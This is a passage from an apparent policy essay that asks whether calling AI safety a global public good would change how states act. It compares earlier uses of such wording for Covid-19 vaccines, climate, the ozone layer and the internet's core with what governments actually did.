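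Repetition could strengthen or weaken the effect of a framing. In Zurich, the label mattered only when people played repeatedly, probably because generous players kept encouraging one another. But those players met new people every round and had only the label and the latest results to guide them. States remember for decades what particular rivals did. American officials judging whether China will keep an agreement can look at how well it kept earlier ones, and that record will probably influence them more than what the two sides call the agreement.

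Laboratory experiments also differ from diplomacy in who chooses the label. An experimenter has no stake in the game and gives every player the same label, whereas in diplomacy one of the players usually proposes it, and the others will ask what that player hopes to gain. Trained negotiators know from practice that an opponent's choice of words can be a tactic. When Chinese leaders call AI an international public good, American officials have reason to interpret this as a demand for chips, and the expectation of cooperation on which the label's effect depends may never form.

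Players in these games also spend their own money and answer to nobody, whereas an official spends taxpayers' money and has to justify it to a minister, a legislature and sometimes voters, any of whom may reject the agreement. This can make the official less responsive to a moral appeal in negotiations. At home, the same appeal could still help the government explain a concession it has decided to make for other reasons.

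Companies in some ways resemble the groups in laboratory experiments more closely, because only a handful build frontier AI and their leaders know one another. Experimenters find it easiest to sustain cooperation in small groups whose members can talk. But managers have duties to shareholders, and competition law may limit what rival developers can say to one another about holding back. That limit could matter a great deal, because in the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, whether participants could talk was the best predictor of whether fines were worthwhile.

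## Vaccines, climate, ozone and the internet as earlier cases

Governments called several other things global public goods, or something similar, before anyone applied the phrase to AI safety. Enough time has passed to compare their statements with their actions. Covid-19 vaccines are the closest case, because leaders used the same phrase while they could still act on it.

### Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 and 2021

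On 19 May 2020, about seven months before mass vaccination began, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed on the World Health Assembly resolution *COVID-19 response* (2020). In it, they recognised "extensive immunization against COVID-19 as a global public good for health" and called for fair access to vaccines, but only in ways consistent with existing treaties, including the one that protects patents. Devex described the resolution as non-binding and led by the European Union.

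Nivedita Saksena, a critic of public-good language in this field, says the resolution's sponsors had wanted to apply the phrase to the vaccine itself. An economist would prefer the final wording, because immunity that stops the virus spreading also protects unvaccinated people. Persad and Emanuel argue in *Can covid-19 vaccines be global public goods?* (BMJ, 2021) that eradicating the disease would be a global public good, but that calling vaccines one is "inaccurate and counterproductive".

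Many leaders, including the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called a future COVID-19 vaccine a global public good in spring 2020. Xi Jinping made a similar promise about Chinese vaccines and pledged $2 billion to the global response, according to a commentary by J. Stephen Morrison reposted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Think Tanks et al* (2020).

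On 13 June, 25 days after the resolution, Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands agreed to buy up to 400 million doses for Europe from AstraZeneca. Other rich countries signed similar advance purchase agreements, in which a government orders a vaccine before any regulator has approved it. *More Pain, More Gain!* counts at least 45 of these agreements, including nine each for the United States and Britain. *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* records that some rich countries had ordered about five doses per person by August 2020. A Johns Hopkins study reported by Health Policy Watch found that more than half of 7.48 billion reserved doses were for high-income countries, which have 14% of the world's people.

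COVAX, the international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines, had to compete with these buyers. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022.

| Date | Doses delivered by COVAX | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 240 million | First dose: 20% of people in low- and lower-middle-income countries, 80% in richer ones |
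| December 2021 | Just under 1 billion | First dose: 8.3% in low-income countries, 57.4% worldwide |
| December 2023 | Nearly 2 billion | Two doses: 57% in the lower-income economies that COVAX served, 67% worldwide |

The September figures come from UN News' *COVID-19* (2021) and UNICEF's *Joint COVAX statement on supply forecast for 2021 and early 2022*. The December 2021 coverage comes from *A Global Study on the Correlates of Gross Domestic Product*, and the last row comes from Gavi (2023), the vaccine alliance that helped run COVAX. The percentages cover different groups of countries, so they do not form a single trend. The gap had narrowed a lot by 2023, but by then vaccines were no longer scarce and many people in poorer countries had already caught the disease.

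COVAX still mattered greatly to the poorest countries. *COVID-19 Vaccines* traces about 11.7 billion doses that governments had obtained by February 2022. Low-income countries, home to roughly 9% of the world's people, had less than 3% of these doses, and COVAX had supplied 53% of the doses they had. High-income countries had bought 91% of theirs directly.

### Why rich countries bought first

The organisations behind COVAX blamed its difficulties on early buying by wealthy nations, export bans, separate deals between manufacturers and countries, production problems and slow applications for approval. By September 2021 their forecast for the year was 25% lower than in June, and Gavi's *COVAX* lists India's export limits first among the reasons. India had stopped most exports during a devastating wave of infections at home, so rich countries were not alone in putting their own citizens first.

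Some of the overbuying was insurance against failed candidates. Shao (2024), in *Hoarding Vaccines or Hedging Vaccine R&D Risks?*, points out that governments did not know which candidates would work, and that a vaccine with a shelf life of three to six months is unsuitable for hoarding. Suppose each candidate has an independent 50% chance of success. A country that orders enough of one vaccine for everybody has a 50% chance of receiving none. If it orders that much of each of five vaccines, the chance falls to about 3%, but on average it receives two and a half times what it needs.

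The need to insure against some vaccines failing explains why governments ordered so many doses better than it explains the order in which countries received them. Once several vaccines had worked, governments with large orders could have let COVAX go ahead of them, as COVAX's leaders asked well-vaccinated countries to do. Rich governments gave money more readily than they gave up their places in the queue. COVAX had raised more than $10 billion by September 2021, and public-good language may have helped with that. But political leaders also appealed to self-interest by telling voters that nobody would be safe until everyone was, and governments had begun planning COVAX before the Assembly adopted its resolution.

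The leaders who called COVID-19 vaccines a global public good then ordered doses for their own people first. This is evidence against the idea that the phrase changes what governments do when that would require a large sacrifice. The phrase may still have helped, since nobody knows how much COVAX would have raised without it.

### Saksena's criticism of the framework

Saksena accepts that the term "global public good" is useful rhetoric for drawing attention to the need for access. Her main objection is that public goods theory is about underprovision, while in 2020 the world also had to decide who would go without vaccines until supplies increased. International health aid was designed to move money from rich countries to poor ones, and had never had to secure scarce doses that rich countries wanted for themselves.

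Saksena also argues that the framework gives duties to states but leaves out the companies that control patents and manufacturing knowledge, so governments become buyers in a market whose rules they do not question. She suggests quotas for poorer countries and limits on patent monopolies. India and South Africa proposed a broad waiver of Covid-19 patents and related rights in October 2020, but members of the World Trade Organization agreed only to a much narrower version in June 2022.

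Her account fits what happened better than the leaders' speeches do, but it is less certain that a different vocabulary would have changed the result. Rich governments that ignored a vague promise to share might also have refused a quota. The advantage of a quota is that other states can see who has broken it. Peacock (2022), in *Vaccine nationalism will persist*, keeps the public-good framework and argues that it needs citizens to be engaged. Engaging citizens might make decisions more legitimate, but it might not have freed any doses, because people generally favour their compatriots.

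### From a phrase to contracts

In the World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025), states tried to write firmer rules for the next pandemic. Article 12, available in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), sets out a bargain. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen will quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer will aim to give WHO access to 20% of its production as it is produced, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. Neither the agreement's preamble nor its list of principles describes vaccines or immunisation as a global public good.

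A manufacturer making a billion doses would thus owe WHO up to 200 million, including at least 100 million free. This is far more precise than the 2020 resolution, but it does not bind any company yet. States can sign the agreement only after they agree on an annex about pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and it will enter into force after 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The text on sharing technology is also weak, because transfers are to take place "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken.

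In May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) explains the two main proposals. African countries want the states that supply pathogens to keep control of samples and raw data, and want users to have legal duties from the start. The EU wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, and warns that heavy duties at the earliest stages could slow research and drive users away. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft contracts that tied access to enforceable benefit-sharing.

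In September 2026, developing countries were still united behind binding contracts with pharmaceutical companies, Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) found some convergence that month but no consensus. In November, negotiators repeated that they would finish the PABS annex to the Pandemic Agreement by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

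Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that exchanging access to pathogens for a share of the benefits gives poorer countries much leverage. A company can often get a pathogen or its sequence from another source, and tracing which one it used may be impractical. Love would impose the duty to share benefits when a company asks a government to authorise or buy its product. This makes sense because a company can find another sample more easily than it can replace its customers. However, the plan needs the governments with the largest markets to enforce it, and the United States left WHO in January 2026.

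### Climate: heritage, concern and responsibility

The wording of climate agreements has changed several times, and each change affected what states were obliged to do. In 1967 Malta proposed that the deep seabed be the common heritage of mankind. Under the 1982 Law of the Sea treaty, this meant that no state could claim the seabed, an international authority would manage it, and countries would share the proceeds of mining. The United States stayed out of the treaty partly because of those terms.

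In 1988 Malta asked the UN General Assembly to declare the climate, like the seabed, part of the common heritage of mankind. The analogy was awkward because the seabed has minerals to share, whereas the main problem with the climate is sharing the cost of protecting it. Many states also disliked the suggestion of international ownership. In December the Assembly instead recognised climate change as a "common concern of mankind", which made it a legitimate subject for international action but left open who should act or pay.

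The 1992 UN climate convention divided duties and costs among countries according to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Developed countries would take the lead, and the richest would help to finance the rest. One reason for this division was that rich countries had caused most of the problem, which would make their share depend on their past emissions. The other was that they could afford to pay more, which would mean their share should fall as other countries grow richer.

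| Wording | Duty | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Common heritage (proposed 1988) | Joint management, by analogy with the seabed | Sharing of benefits |
| Common concern (1988) | Cooperation in general terms | Unsettled |
| Differentiated responsibilities (1992) | All act, and developed countries lead | The richest countries help to finance the others |
| The same, "in the light of different national circumstances" (Paris, 2015) | Every country sets its own target | Developed countries must provide finance, and others may |

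The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets for industrialised countries only. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that did not also commit developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement added the words "in the light of different national circumstances", which came from a joint announcement by the United States and China in November 2014. This wording helped the two rivals sign because each government could present the deal at home as fair. But the agreement also let each country choose its own target, and it is hard to say which concession mattered more.

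Countries have changed their conduct on climate less than their wording. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and reached that sum two years late. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about two-thirds between 1990 and 2024. They would probably have risen further without climate policy, but much of the recent progress comes from falling prices for solar panels and batteries, which give countries a reason to change regardless of what they think they owe. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

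But the idea of a shared interest has had a legal effect. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states' duties to protect the climate are owed to all other states, partly because they have a common interest in the atmosphere. A state may therefore be able to complain about another's emissions without showing special harm to itself. The opinion is not binding, and it came 37 years after Malta's proposal.

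Developing countries tried to bring differentiated responsibilities into the pandemic talks. *Thematic Text Comparison* (Hosseinalipour and Morich, 2023) compares two drafts of the agreement. The February 2023 draft included the principle and gave states with more resources a greater share of responsibility. By May, the principle was one of three options. Another referred to common responsibilities and different capabilities, and the third left the subject out. The final agreement recognises different levels of "capacities and capabilities", which acknowledges that some countries can do less without saying that others must do more. Poorer countries that want "capacity before compliance" in AI could likewise see their limits acknowledged without richer countries taking on greater responsibility.

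### Ozone: a treaty that paid states to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of the four cases. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and aerosol sprays that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified it. Countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

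The negotiators wrote about protecting human health and the environment. Economists mostly started using the treaty as an example of a global public good afterwards, so the phrase can't have caused the agreement.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The cause of the hole was still uncertain in 1987, so negotiators agreed to cut CFCs by half and review the evidence regularly. When scientists confirmed the cause, governments tightened the limits.

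The United States, the largest producer, also had a strong interest in acting. In the 1980s its government estimated that the treaty's limits would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers over more than a century, at about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others did too. Because the United States stood to gain even by acting alone, the world was close to what Olson called a privileged group. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares these figures with estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, which put the cost to the United States at $325 billion and the benefits at $12 billion. Later estimates of climate damage are much higher, but these figures help to explain why the United States led on ozone and held back on climate.

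American companies had commercial reasons to support a treaty. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, backed international limits in 1986. It preferred rules that also applied to its European competitors, and it could hope to sell substitutes. Historians disagree about how much the prospect of those sales mattered, since DuPont had earlier opposed regulation and set aside its research on substitutes.

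Other countries might still have stayed out and taken over the trade in CFCs. To prevent this, members agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later to stop importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Suppose staying out saves a country 3 but costs it 0.5 in lost trade for every large economy in the treaty. The country gains 2 by staying out if two large economies have joined, but loses 1 if eight have. Once more than six have joined, the country does better by joining too, so the treaty becomes a problem of coordination rather than sacrifice.

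The ozone treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund's budget for the first three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty applied differentiated responsibility two years before the climate convention named the principle, and it made the duty to pay much clearer than the convention did. The fund has received several billion dollars since 1991, far less than the cost of replacing the world's energy system.

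Outsiders could also check compliance without inspecting factories. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and in 2019 others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted against illegal production.

Like the CFC industry, frontier AI has few large producers. But DuPont could replace CFCs with other refrigerants, while an AI developer that holds back a more capable model may have no safer product of equal value to sell. Other countries also can't detect a secret training run by sampling the air, as they can with CFC emissions.

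### The public core of the internet

In 2015 the Dutch scholar Dennis Broeders proposed in *The Public Core of the Internet* that governments treat the internet's main protocols and infrastructure as a global public good and not interfere with them. This core includes the system that turns website names into numerical addresses and the rules for routing data between networks. The proposal addressed a current worry, because Edward Snowden had revealed two years earlier how far American and British intelligence agencies had gone to exploit such systems.

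Diplomats and experts took up the idea quickly. In 2017 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an expert group partly funded by the Dutch government, called on states and others not to damage the core intentionally and substantially. About 50 governments supported similar language in the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in 2018. The United States, China and Russia did not, though the United States joined in 2021. The EU called the core a global public good in its Cybersecurity Act of 2019 and told its cybersecurity agency to support the core's security.

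In 2021 a UN working group open to every state used weaker wording because all members, including rivals, had to agree. It expressed concern about threats to the "general availability or integrity of the Internet", which kept much of the substance but dropped both "public core" and "public good". Broeders' phrase has still got further into official texts than "AI safety as a global public good" has so far.

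A change in conduct is much harder to find. In 2019 security researchers at Cisco reported that attackers had tampered with website addresses to spy on at least 40 organisations in 13 countries. The researchers attributed the campaign to a state and said it had been active since 2017, when the norm was already spreading. Governments have also continued to cut off their own populations from the internet, although a national shutdown doesn't necessarily harm the global core.

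No state has tried to bring down the whole internet, but even before Broeders's 2015 report, states had good reasons not to. Their banks, companies and spies depend on it, and its engineers have spread the address system over many machines around the world. In March 2022 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, refused Ukraine's request to remove Russia's domains. ICANN cited its neutrality and technical role, and would probably have made the same decision without the report.

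The norm may still have helped in ways that are hard to observe. A diplomat can cite it when protesting an attack, and a military lawyer can use it to argue against a risky operation, but evidence of that would be in classified files.

### What four cases can establish

| Case | Wording | What parties did | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccines | States called immunisation a global public good, and leaders said the same of vaccines (2020) | Funded COVAX, but ordered first for their own people | Scarcity, uncertainty about which vaccines would work, voters, export bans |
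| Climate | "Common concern" (1988), then differentiated responsibilities (1992) | Nearly all joined, but targets and finance fell short | High costs, rivalry over who should act, cheaper clean energy |
| Ozone | Health and the environment, with public-good language mainly afterwards | Phased out almost all the controlled chemicals | American self-interest, trade measures, a fund, substitutes |
| Internet | Broeders called the core a global public good (2015), and the EU followed (2019) | Repeated the norm, with no clear change in conduct | States' own dependence on the internet, resilient design |

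Advocates tend to use public-good language when a problem is hard and ordinary incentives have failed. The table therefore does not show that such language makes cooperation less likely, even though parties achieved most in the case where they used it least.

The ozone case cannot show which of its features mattered most, because it had clear science, a willing great power, trade measures, a fund and available substitutes all at once. The climate case lacked several of these, so comparing the two cases cannot separate the features' effects. The timing of China's and India's decisions suggests that the fund was important, but both countries also faced the trade restrictions.

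People who write about AI choose these cases partly because they are well known. A less selective comparison would include problems that governments solved without calling them global public goods, and others that they gave that label and then forgot. The internet case is also harder to judge, because success there means attacks that did not happen.

Evidence from within a single case is more useful than comparisons between cases. Within a month, the same governments endorsed the phrase "global public good" for vaccines and placed their own orders, so differences in country, period or problem are unlikely to explain the gap between their words and actions. But this is only one case, from an emergency in which leaders feared for their own citizens' lives. Governments might be more generous with AI safety research, which they can share without giving up their own supply, but they probably wouldn't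 be more willing to restrain their AI development.
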